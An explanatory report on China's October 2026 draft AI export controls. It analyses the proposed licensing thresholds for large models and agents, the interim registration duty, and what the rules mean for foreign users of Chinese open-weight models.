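# China's October 2026 Draft AI Export Controls and the Future of Its Open-Weight Models Abroad

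## Open-weight models and China's technology export list

Developers, companies and research institutes around the world build on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export the country restricts. Chinese companies would then need a licence to export the largest and highest-ranked models. The ministries promise to grant licences almost automatically for open releases, but the proposal has raised the question of whether foreign users can still count on getting future models.

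A week later, the commentator Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), described the fear that Beijing might cut off tools that so many people now depend on. She thought this could hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad more than China's own AI industry. Whether the fear is justified depends on what a user has after downloading a model and how far a Chinese export list reaches.

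### What a downloaded model is

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief on China's open models, defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input. Software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a likely next piece of text. Anyone who has the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

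Larger models need more powerful computers. Chinese developers publish models with about a billion weights, which run on a phone, and models with a trillion, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025. At one byte per weight, the small model takes up about a gigabyte and the large one about a terabyte. To run at a useful speed, the large model normally has to be spread across the memory of several data-centre chips.

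An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, use and modify. Few developers also publish their training data and code, and many people refuse to call a model open source without them. A hospital in Nairobi can fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model, which means training it further on the hospital's own examples. But without the original training data and code, the hospital cannot rebuild the model from scratch, and it cannot learn from the weights alone how to make the model's successor.

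The best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund; the technology group Alibaba (Qwen); and the start-ups Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). That day, an account affiliated with Chinese state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration of open releases for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

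### Who can cut off a user abroad

A user in São Paulo can access one of these models by sending requests to the developer's own servers through an application programming interface (API), without ever holding the weights. The developer can end this access within hours by closing accounts or blocking a country, and its government can order it to do so. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026).

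Self-hosting is much harder to interrupt. The user runs the downloaded weights on their own or rented computers, and the model needs no connection to its developer, so neither the developer nor the Chinese government can switch it off. A data centre can end the lease on rented machines, and the user's own government can ban the model, but the user can copy the file to other machines.

Few users own the hardware to run a trillion-weight model, though. A cloud company can download the weights and sell access to them, and its customers send requests and get answers just as they would through the developer's API. The developer has no technical means of stopping a host that has its own copy, but the host can cut off access, and so can the government it answers to. A customer whose host drops the model can look for another host or download the weights.

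Open weights free users from depending on a Chinese company only if they can run the model on a non-Chinese host. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Customers who use the models through Huawei's cloud still depend on a Chinese company for every answer, even though the models are open.

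In December 2024, DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. Licence terms like these give a developer a legal claim against a host even where the developer has no technical control over the model. During 2025, the big developers moved to more permissive terms. DeepSeek put R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba put Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, both standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

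### Why the old file is safe and the next one is not

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. If the developer deletes its page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, downloaded copies will still run. The MIT and Apache licenses also allow people who hold copies to repost them. The developer cannot list these people, because users can run an open model on any machine that is big enough, and there is no central record of where they do.

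An export ban would come too late for model weights that have already been published, and the draft does not impose one. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce announcement that contains the draft, excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

The Chinese government can keep the next version of a model at home if it acts before the weights are uploaded. Until then, the company that trained the model controls the copies, and a company in China has offices, executives and bank accounts within reach of Chinese law. Users abroad would keep the versions they already had, but these would become outdated. Meinhardt and colleagues expect that the set of most advanced models could easily change in a matter of months. Fine-tuning would slow the decline for particular tasks, but users would need the new weights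 to benefit from the developer's next big training run.

Developers can also withhold a model only in part. In July 2026, after the press had reported officials' talks with AI companies but before a draft existed, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advised readers to stop assuming that every future release from Alibaba, Zhipu (the older name of Z.ai) or DeepSeek would be available globally, immediately and with downloadable weights. A developer may drop just one of these by offering its flagship only in China, publishing the weights months after opening the API, or publishing a smaller model and selling access to the large one. It may also do any of this for commercial reasons, without official involvement, so it will be hard for outsiders to tell why a particular model's weights have not appeared.

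### The Catalogue

The ministries want to extend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and a set of regulations on the import and export of technology. The legislature last revised the law in December 2025, with effect from 1 March 2026. The regulations have been in force since 1 January 2002. JETRO's *輸入関連法* (2025), a list of Chinese trade laws from Japan's trade promotion agency, records amendments to them in 2011, 2019 and 2020.

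Article 16 of China's Foreign Trade Law, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter* (2025), permits the free import and export of goods and technologies unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. Article 18 allows exceptions on broad grounds, including national security, public morality and building up a particular domestic industry, and has an open-ended clause for other cases under laws and regulations. Article 20 makes the commerce ministry, with other departments, responsible for drawing up the lists, and Article 21 requires licences for restricted technologies.

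Every technology in China therefore falls into one of three export classes, which a Japanese law firm sets out in JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025). Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad, and they need a licence for restricted ones. Technologies outside the Catalogue are free to export, but the exporter must still register the contract. The Catalogue's restricted section is much longer than its prohibited section, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has translated the whole list.

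In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson described the October proposal to revise the Catalogue as routine, the latest of several revisions since 2001 that have added some entries and removed others. JETRO counts the July 2025 revision as the fourth. The 2020 revision became known abroad for its relevance to the sale of TikTok. In 2025 the ministries removed traditional Chinese building techniques and added methods of making battery cathode materials, where these meet certain technical conditions. China Daily reported at the time that they also changed the entry on metallurgy, notably for lithium extraction and gallium production.

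CSET reads the battery entries as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in those technologies. Language models only partly fit that pattern. Meinhardt and colleagues found that, on one popular leaderboard in December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open-weight model, but the best closed American models still narrowly led them all.

Model weights also fit awkwardly into a list that officials built around industrial know-how. A battery maker can sell its batteries abroad while keeping the manufacturing process at home, and the ministry's spokesperson confirmed that the controls do not cover products made with the newly listed technologies. A model file, however, is both the product and a large part of the know-how. The regulations define export as the transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic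 and technical cooperation. In applying that definition to AI, the ministry has considered whether the restricted technology itself moves, so installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as export, but using one to answer foreign users' requests through an API, an app or a website does not.

The draft therefore leaves API access alone, even though that is where foreign users are easiest to cut off, and would make self-hosting, where they are safest, depend on a licence. Beijing could still restrict API access. The Foreign Trade Law has a separate chapter on services, and Article 29 lets the state restrict trade in services for reasons that again include national security. The ministries have not proposed using that article here.

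Beijing can also stop an export before it finishes revising the Catalogue. Under the second paragraph of Article 20, the commerce ministry may, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), temporarily prohibit or restrict the export of a technology that is not on the list. On 16 October the ministries imposed a milder measure, requiring certain exports to be registered beforehand, while the draft remained open for public comment until 15 November.

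### The other export regime

News about Chinese export controls usually concerns a different system from the technology export list. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, Beijing licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. It has used this system to restrict exports of critical minerals during its trade conflict with the United States. The system's official purpose is to protect national security and meet international obligations such as non-proliferation. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, judge that its main objective is deterrence and coercion in economic warfare, with industrial policy as a secondary aim.

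By contrast, *Rethinking Technology Export Controls* (Combs 2026), an essay in the newsletter of the consultancy Trivium China, describes the Catalogue as "routine industrial policy, not economic warfare". This distinction explains why a new entry is not by itself a move against Washington, but it describes the Catalogue's past better than it describes the October draft. The ministry justified the AI entries largely on security grounds, including the danger that hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure. Article 18 allows for that reasoning, and JETRO notes that both systems ultimately serve national security.

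The procedures differ more clearly than the purposes:

| | The Catalogue | Dual-use controls |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Foreign Trade Law | Export Control Law |
| What counts as export | Transfer of technology from China to abroad | The same for dual-use items, and also supply by Chinese persons or firms to foreign ones |
| Who reviews | Provincial commerce and science departments | Commerce ministry |
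| Proof of end user and end use | Not among the main documents | Required |
| Time limit | 30 working days for a letter of intent, then 15 for the licence | 45 working days, longer in grave cases |
| What a licence covers | One contract | Exports within a period, at most one year for a single licence and three for a general one |

As JETRO understands the rules, a technology that counts as dual-use goes through the dual-use procedure alone and does not need both licences. The government's choice of list matters for open-weight models because the dual-use list requires a certificate stating who will use the technology and for what, which a developer that posts a file for the whole world cannot produce.

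The Catalogue's ordinary procedure suits public downloads only slightly better. The exporter first obtains a letter of intent, then signs a contract with the foreign recipient, then applies for the licence, but someone who downloads a public model has signed no such contract. This may be one reason the ministries offer a simplified procedure, automatic licensing, for open-source releases. Even for the interim registration, the ministry asks for the recipient's details and the destination country. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed this registration for open releases within a week of the announcement, so the ministry evidently accepts some answer to those questions for models that anyone can download.

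## What the October 2026 draft would control and what it leaves free

The annex to Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026 lists 40 technologies that the two ministries want to add to the Catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, a commerce ministry spokesperson told the press in answers carried by ifeng. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Some, such as the one on chip design, don't directly affect models that people abroad might download.

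The official texts differ in legal weight. The registration duty in the announcement has bound exporters since the day it was published, while the annex is only a proposal. The spokesperson's answers explain how the ministry means to apply that proposal. Much of the reassurance for foreign users comes from these answers, including the clearest statement that API access would remain uncontrolled. The ministry could change its interpretation more easily than it could change a published list.

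### The three tests for large models

The annex entry on the largest models has the number 266504X. The final X stands for *xianzhi*, restricted; prohibited entries end in J, for *jinzhi*. The news site Token Runner went through the annex item by item, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives three alternative tests. A developer would need a licence to export a model that meets any one of them:

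- training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP);
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability at a "globally leading level" (达到全球领先水平), which a note in the annex defines as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Parameters here are the same thing as weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which engineers usually estimate at six per active parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Many large models activate only a small share of their parameters for any given token, so a huge model can take relatively little compute to train. A model with 3 trillion parameters that activates 50 billion at a time and learns from 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is roughly an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model would need a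 licence because of its size. A model with only 500 billion parameters, all active on every token, would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train on the same text and would need a licence because of its compute.

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Training compute is harder to check from outside, because the developer may not publish how much text it used or how many extra training runs it made.

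Unlike the fixed thresholds, the top-ten test depends on how a model ranks against others, so even a small model could meet it by performing very well. A model that ranks eighth in spring may rank fifteenth by autumn, and its developer could then export it without a licence if the model met neither of the other tests. The fixed thresholds will probably cover more models each year as developers train bigger ones. The spokesperson promised to adjust the list as technology develops and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but gave no timetable.

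It is also unclear how a developer should apply the top-ten test. Public evaluations cover coding, mathematics, general chat and much else, and a model can rank fourth on one and thirtieth on another. The definition, as Token Runner gives it, does not specify which evaluations count or how many top-ten places are enough. The developer also has to decide before release whether it needs a licence, but a new model usually has no public ranking until after release, so the developer would have to guess from its own test runs.

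### Training data, agents and dangerous uses

Some entries apply to models of any size. The ministries would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service (entry 266501J), and would restrict those trained on "important data". China's 2021 Data Security Law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood and major public interests. Important data is a lower grade, and the law requires regions and government departments to list it for their own fields.

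Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, confirms that these data entries apply regardless of how many parameters a model has. Even a model small enough to run on a laptop could therefore fall under an outright ban. Foreign users would have trouble predicting this, because the weights do not come with a list of the training documents and few developers publish one.

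Accounts differ slightly on what the core-data entry covers. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a ban on the "core technologies" of such models. The Chinese wording in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) names the models themselves. The difference would matter to a developer that wanted to sell its training methods to a foreign partner but keep the weights in China.

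Agents are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out using software tools. The ministries would restrict exports of the more powerful ones. According to Token Runner, the thresholds are breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 tools. It is unclear from the summary whether an agent has to meet all three or just one. The ministries would prohibit exports of high-performance agents designed specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. A developer that publishes a model together with software for running it as a team of agents would therefore have to check both.

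Two entries concern cyber security. The ministries would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. These entries seem to be aimed at specialised tools, but a general-purpose model that is very good at programming can often do both jobs. The spokesperson did not explain when such a model would count as a listed technology. This matters a great deal for an open release, because a developer can get a licence for a restricted technology but not for a prohibited one.

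### What stays outside the rules

The announcement's exclusion for technology already in the public domain has no cut-off date. A model that a developer lawfully publishes while the draft is pending should therefore count as public by the time the new Catalogue takes effect, and the exclusion would cover more models with each release.

The public-domain exclusion does not necessarily let a developer avoid the paperwork by publishing first, since publishing is what makes the technology available abroad. The exclusion also presumably covers only what the developer has made public. A lab that has published a model's weights but not its training code would still have to check the code against the annex before selling it to a foreign company.

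The rules also don't cover serving foreign customers through an API, an app or a website, even if the model is restricted. The spokesperson added that they don't cover SaaS (software as a service, where the customer rents a finished application that the vendor runs) or lightweight deployment on the user's own device.

On-device use is harder to reconcile with the ministry's test of whether restricted technology leaves China, because some weights end up on a phone or laptop abroad. The most likely explanation is that a version small enough for a phone no longer counts as the restricted model, because it has far fewer than 2 trillion parameters and would rarely rank in a global top ten. But the spokesperson gave no size limit for "lightweight", so a company that wants to put a compressed model on a powerful workstation abroad has no stated limit to check it against.

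All these exclusions apply to restricted models. The spokesperson did not say whether a company could offer a *prohibited* model, such as one trained on core data, to foreign users through an API. The entry for core-data models describes them as models that provide services, so a cautious company would not assume that API access is allowed.

### Automatic licensing and the promise to partner countries

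The draft rules cover new open releases. For models that meet one of the tests, the ministries promise automatic licensing, with the stated aim of letting companies export almost as soon as they report (即报即出). They promise the same treatment to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, send chip designs to foreign factories, do joint research with foreign resources or take part in setting international standards.

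Installing a restricted model on servers abroad also needs a licence, but it can qualify for automatic licensing where the risk is relatively controllable, for example when the company uses its own overseas cloud. The Chinese wording is slightly weaker than for open-source release, where the spokesperson said that automatic licensing applies, not that it can apply. A company deploying on its own cloud may still find the procedure much easier than one handing the model to somebody else.

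Officials have to issue even an automatic licence, and the announcement does not specify how much room they would have in practice to delay or refuse one.

The promise to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body China proposed in July 2025, is vaguer. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for technology exports that members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. The spokesperson did not say what procedure this would involve, whether it would be faster than automatic licensing, or whether it would help an ordinary company in a member country, such as a start-up that wants to buy a licence for a restricted model.

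### The registration duty since 16 October

While the draft is pending, anyone who exports a technology listed in the annex has to register on the commerce ministry's online platform first. The duty runs until the revised Catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had begun but not finished when the announcement appeared. China's Ministry of Commerce lists four situations that trigger it:

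1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property.
2. The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign entity.
4. The ministry expressly requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

The form asks for basic information about the exporter and the recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the export's expected value. An exporter sending several technologies to the same recipient at once may put them on one form, but should otherwise normally file a separate form for each. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, but can consult the ministries if they have trouble.

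The second situation naturally fits open releases, since an open licence gives people abroad permission to use the model. MiniMax's experience supports this reading. According to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the registration needed for the open release and overseas licensing of several models, some already released and others still to come. So a company can register several models in one round, including models it has not yet published.

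It is less clear why MiniMax registered models it had already released, since the draft does not cover public technology. The company may have released them after 16 October, wanted cover for commercial licences still running, or just been careful. Yicai's report of the company's notice does not include a reason.

The registration duty covers every technology in the annex, including the 14 that the ministries propose to prohibit. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not provide for officials to approve or reject a registration. For now, the announcement therefore lets a company export any of the 14 after registering. But the ministry would learn about the export beforehand and could use its powers under the Foreign Trade Law to stop it.

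### How the rules would apply to particular cases

The table applies these texts to the cases that matter most to foreign users. The ministry has ruled directly on only some of these cases, and the other entries follow from the texts' wording. A "restricted model" is one that meets at least one of the three tests.

| Case | Interim rule, in force now | If the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
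| A foreign company calls a restricted model through its developer's API | No registration | Outside the rules |
| A foreign user downloads a model published before 16 October | No registration | Outside the rules |
| A developer publishes a new model that meets none of the tests | No registration, unless another entry covers the model | No licence, unless another entry covers the model |
| A developer publishes a new restricted model | Registration before release | Licence, with automatic licensing promised |
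| A developer publishes a new model trained on core data | Registration before release | Prohibited |
| A developer runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Registration if it licenses the model for use there | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A developer privately licenses a restricted model's weights to a foreign cloud company | Registration | Licence, probably through the ordinary procedure |
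| A foreign buyer takes over a Chinese lab that owns a restricted model | Registration before control changes hands | Licence if the technology moves abroad; unclear if only the shares do |

The API case is the easiest, although the spokesperson's answer was about the period after the new Catalogue takes effect. Nothing suggests that the interim rule is stricter. None of the first three situations that trigger registration obviously covers an API call, so the ministry would have to use its power to add cases if it wanted to require registration for one.

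The developer of a model that was public before 16 October has nothing left to export. A foreign cloud company that hosts such a model is not a Chinese exporter and needs no permission from Beijing, though it may still need to follow the developer's licence terms.

Smaller open releases are usually new models below the thresholds. The developer only has to make sure that no other entry applies, mainly the ones on training data and cyber tools. A small model that does unexpectedly well could still meet the top-ten test.

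Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a real example of a new release above the thresholds. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported on 21 November that the company had recently published the model's full weights, and called it the largest open model in the world by number of parameters. Kimi K3 already had 2.8 trillion parameters in July, according to Science and Technology Daily, so K3.1 Pro must be well over the 2-trillion threshold. If Moonshot published it after 16 October, as the report's timing suggests, it had to register first. Under the new Catalogue it would have needed a licence.

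The draft appears to treat a private licence to a foreign cloud company less favourably than an open release. A lab that gives its weights to one known company in Brazil would probably go through the ordinary review, while a lab that gives the same weights to everyone is promised an automatic export licence. If Beijing only wanted to limit who holds powerful models, it would do the opposite. The spokesperson presented the easier treatment as support for open-source innovation. If the automatic procedure really is quick, it gives a developer a reason to publish a model openly when it might otherwise have sold the weights to a few customers. The stricter review of private licences makes no difference to a foreign cloud company that waits for the open release and downloads the weights.

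The sale of a lab is the hardest case. Under the interim rule, a change of owner or controller triggers registration even if every server and engineer stays in Beijing. The spokesperson's test for the permanent rules is whether technology moves out of China. Copying the weights to a buyer's headquarters abroad would clearly meet that test. If the buyer left everything in place, the sale itself might not, but the buyer would need a licence to use the restricted model's weights in its own data centres later. It would be surprising if the ministries monitored such sales during the interim and then left them unregulated, so the final text could well be more explicit on this point.

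### The legal position on 6 December 2026

Token Runner found no final or amended list on the ministry's pages on 28 October. The comment period closed on 15 November, and by 6 December no final Catalogue, revised draft or detailed guidance had come to light. The registration duty is therefore the only part of the October package in force, and developers do not yet need a licence under the new AI entries.

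Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, took part in discussions of the draft before it came out. They told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting some of the AI entries to follow developments in the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Companies have been asking for guidance and now want to know whether clearer operating instructions will follow. The account also noted that the ministry had explained in more detail what it would leave alone than what it would control. This helps anyone selling API access, but it is not much use to a developer trying to work out whether its new model is in the global top ten.

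If the ministries took as long as they did with two earlier revisions, the AI entries would become law between late April and early October 2027. The ministries put one of those revisions out for comment on 30 December 2022, closed comments on 28 January 2023, and published the final list on 21 December 2023, almost 11 months later. They moved faster on the battery entries. Comments on that draft closed on 1 February 2025, and the final version, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), came out on 15 July. Two cases are weak evidence, and the ministries may feel more urgency about AI than they did about batteries.

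Developers may get little warning. The 2023 list took effect on the day the ministries published it. If they do the same again, a lab could immediately need a licence for a large model it has registered but not yet uploaded.

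## The official case that open release stays free

Chinese officials say the controls do not cover models that are already public, and that a company publishing a new one will get its licence almost as soon as it reports the release. If they are right, developers abroad who depend on Chinese open-weight models need not worry about losing the models they have or about new ones drying up, and the draft would change little about open releases except the paperwork.

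The commerce ministry made this case on 16 October, when it published the draft. Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's People's Daily, added supporting comments from Chinese experts the same day. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published the fullest version on 22 October, in response to talk among investors and foreign policy researchers that China was about to end AI exports. Both outlets draw on the same ministry answers, so their agreement is weak evidence, but readers can check several of the arguments against the draft.

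### Routine, and aimed at no country

The ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, region or entity. The second claim fits the published text well. The announcement names no destination, and the thresholds for large models are the same for exports to Germany as for exports to the United States. The timing also counts against simple retaliation. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials were already preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, before US agencies accused Chinese companies in September of training their models on the outputs of American ones.

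The description of the draft as "routine" is harder to accept, because although the procedure is familiar, recent revisions mostly shortened the list. In 2023 the ministries removed 34 entries and added 4, cutting the list from 164 to 134, according to *因时而变* by Duan Zhichao, Lu Xuezhen and colleagues (2024) of the law firm Han Kun. In July 2025 they removed three entries and added one, according to the ministry's answers to the press at the time. The October draft would add 40 technologies, and the announcement mentions no removals.

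Some of the draft's defenders also describe it as more than a routine update. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that certain countries restrict China's research while directly or indirectly forcing China to hand over technology. He said updating the Catalogue would help prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work.

Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou magazine Nanfengchuang, traces the tighter policy partly to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. This history makes the revision look less routine, but it supports the case that open release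 will stay free, because officials who want to stop an American company from buying a Chinese start-up have no obvious reason to stop the start-up from publishing a model.

### Numbers in place of guesswork

Yuyuan Tantian argues that measurable limits save companies from guessing what regulators want and let officials concentrate on the exports that carry real risk. The compute and parameter thresholds support this, since a lab with a 300-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 operations knows at once that it is below both.

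Fixed numbers also limit officials' discretion. An official who dislikes a particular release will find it hard to classify the model as restricted if it is small, ranks fortieth and was trained on ordinary web text. A developer would have much weaker grounds to object under a vague rule about "advanced models".

The limits for agents are even more detailed. According to Rong, the technology is restricted if it meets the conditions for any one of planning, teamwork or tool use. The planning conditions are met if an agent divides tasks with at least 80% accuracy and succeeds on 90% of the subtasks. The teamwork conditions are met if a team of agents takes no more than twice as long as a single agent and reaches at least 85% consistency. The tool-use conditions are met if an agent chooses the right tool at least 90% of the time and succeeds as often when it combines three or more.

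These numbers are precise, but it isn't clear how a company should measure them. An agent might succeed on 95% of travel bookings and 40% of software repairs, and Rong's account of the entry includes no standard set of tasks. The test for ranking in the global top ten has a similar problem. In the answers ifeng carried, the spokesperson claimed only that *most* of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators. So the draft removes much of the guesswork, though some remains for the strongest models and agents.

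### How much stays free to export

The spokesperson also said that "the vast majority" of AI technologies would remain freely exportable, as translated in *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily. This is an official forecast, but it has a basis in law because any technology not in the Catalogue is free to export, and the draft adds only 23 AI entries. Ren Qing, a partner at the Beijing firm Global Law Office, told the paper that the additions cover only core, foundational and advanced technologies and would not unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries.

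This should reassure a hospital that fine-tunes a mid-sized model. It is less reassuring for a cloud company that sells access to the best open model, because the draft focuses on the most advanced models. An unnamed solar executive described the strategy to Global Times as fully opening up mature technologies while precisely safeguarding advanced ones. The same strategy applied to AI would leave foreign users with plenty of models but not the newest. The official case therefore also depends on special treatment for open release.

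### The promise of quick approval

The body of the ministry's announcement contains the exclusion for models that are already public. The treatment of future releases is harder to find. The body offers automatic licensing for some biomedical exports but does not mention it for AI, and refers readers to an annex for the detailed policy notes. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the state news agency's English report that evening, likewise included the public-domain exclusion for AI and the automatic licences for biomedicine but did not mention automatic licences for open AI releases.

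That promise appears in the spokesperson's answers, and China Daily attributes it to the draft itself. The spokesperson said that automatic licensing and similar measures apply to open-sourcing AI technology, which would "basically" allow export on reporting. China Daily limits the relief to "eligible" exports, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) says open-source exports "could qualify". The differences in wording may only reflect journalists' caution in translating. Still, the speed of approval rests on an official's description of a procedure that does not exist yet, whereas the exclusion for published models is in the proposed rules.

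The best argument for taking the promise seriously is that officials had no need to make it. They could have excluded published models, required ordinary licences for everything new and said nothing more about open source. Instead, the spokesperson named encouraging openness as one of two main considerations behind the AI entries and listed open-sourcing first among the exports that would get easier treatment. A government preparing to end open releases would make trouble for itself by publicly promising this a few months earlier. DeepSeek and MiniMax also completed their interim registrations within a week, though registration is a lighter requirement than a licence.

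Readers outside the ministry interpreted the draft similarly. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, wrote in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that previously opened models are outside the rules and that future open releases can get automatic licences. Rong concluded that the feared retreat from open release would not happen. In Rong's reading, the real limits fall on the transfers, licences and changes of control that companies must now register, and on installing unpublished restricted models overseas.

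However, Rong also describes the draft as the start of a phase that puts "technology sovereignty" first. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times likewise qualified its reassuring headline with a "yet". These readings carry more weight than another state newspaper's would, because the writers saw tightening elsewhere in the policy. But they relied on the same ministry answers, and none of them had seen an automatic licence issued.

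### What the companies changed

The ministry says it consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before publishing anything. The two Dacheng lawyers who took part in the discussions back up this account. One of them, Liu Hongmei, told Yuyuan Tantian that the new rules would not disrupt companies' existing overseas operations and business plans, because companies can apply for licences to export restricted technologies.

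The lawyers have first-hand knowledge, but they spoke through an account affiliated with state media, and the article doesn't give an example of an entry that changed. Outsiders have no earlier draft to compare. How much the changes matter depends on whether companies won a higher parameter threshold, the automatic procedure for open releases, or just clearer wording on chip design.

The 2023 revision is better evidence that Chinese officials listen. Duan and colleagues at Han Kun, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, compared the public draft with the final list long before the present dispute. They found that the ministries had made further deletions and narrowed or clarified several new entries on frontier technologies in response to industry comments. They judged the result good news for internet, AI, solar and biomedical companies expanding abroad, though less so for makers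 of high-performance drones. On that precedent, the final AI entries could well be milder than the October draft.

Consultation offers limited help to users abroad, because the companies consulted want to earn money overseas and most could do that through API access even if they stopped publishing weights. A lab that is willing to keep its flagship model closed for commercial reasons has little reason to defend open releases for users who download them for free.

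### Controlling the export rather than the technology

Yuyuan Tantian says the rules manage the export of technology, not the technology itself. A Chinese lab may train as large a model as it likes, use it in China and sell its answers to customers in Brazil. Officials become involved when the lab sends the restricted technology itself abroad. This matches the spokesperson's test of whether technology leaves China.

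This protects the companies' online business but does much less for open release, because publishing a model's weights both exports the technology and spreads it. An official who controls that export therefore controls whether foreigners get the model at all.

Not all the entries fit the slogan, either. The proposed ban on models trained on core data depends on how a developer made the model. Yuyuan Tantian itself stresses that the strictness of the rules for agents depends on who uses the technology and for what.

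### The contrast with the United States

The official side argues that Washington classifies countries by how much it trusts them, while Beijing uses objective measures to classify technologies. Yuyuan Tantian gives two examples of the American approach. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have controlled advanced chips and some model weights according to their destination. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies control the AI supply chain, draw in more countries and isolate their adversaries.

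Neither example is current US law. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect, and Amodei's coalition is a company executive's proposal. The framework is also an awkward comparison for Beijing because it was more permissive than the Chinese draft about publishing weights. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in the Chinese draft, but exempted open-weight models. The Chinese draft would require a licence to publish weights, even if an automatic one.

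Later American measures would have supported the point better. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models, whereas the Chinese draft does not restrict foreigners' online access. On 20 October the commerce ministry protested against a US order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In September the ministry had already accused Washington of "double standards" over the advisory on Chinese companies' training methods. It said that China encourages open source, cooperation and sharing, in the translation published as Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. But the US order restricts what American agencies buy and has no bearing on whether China will let its own models leave the country.

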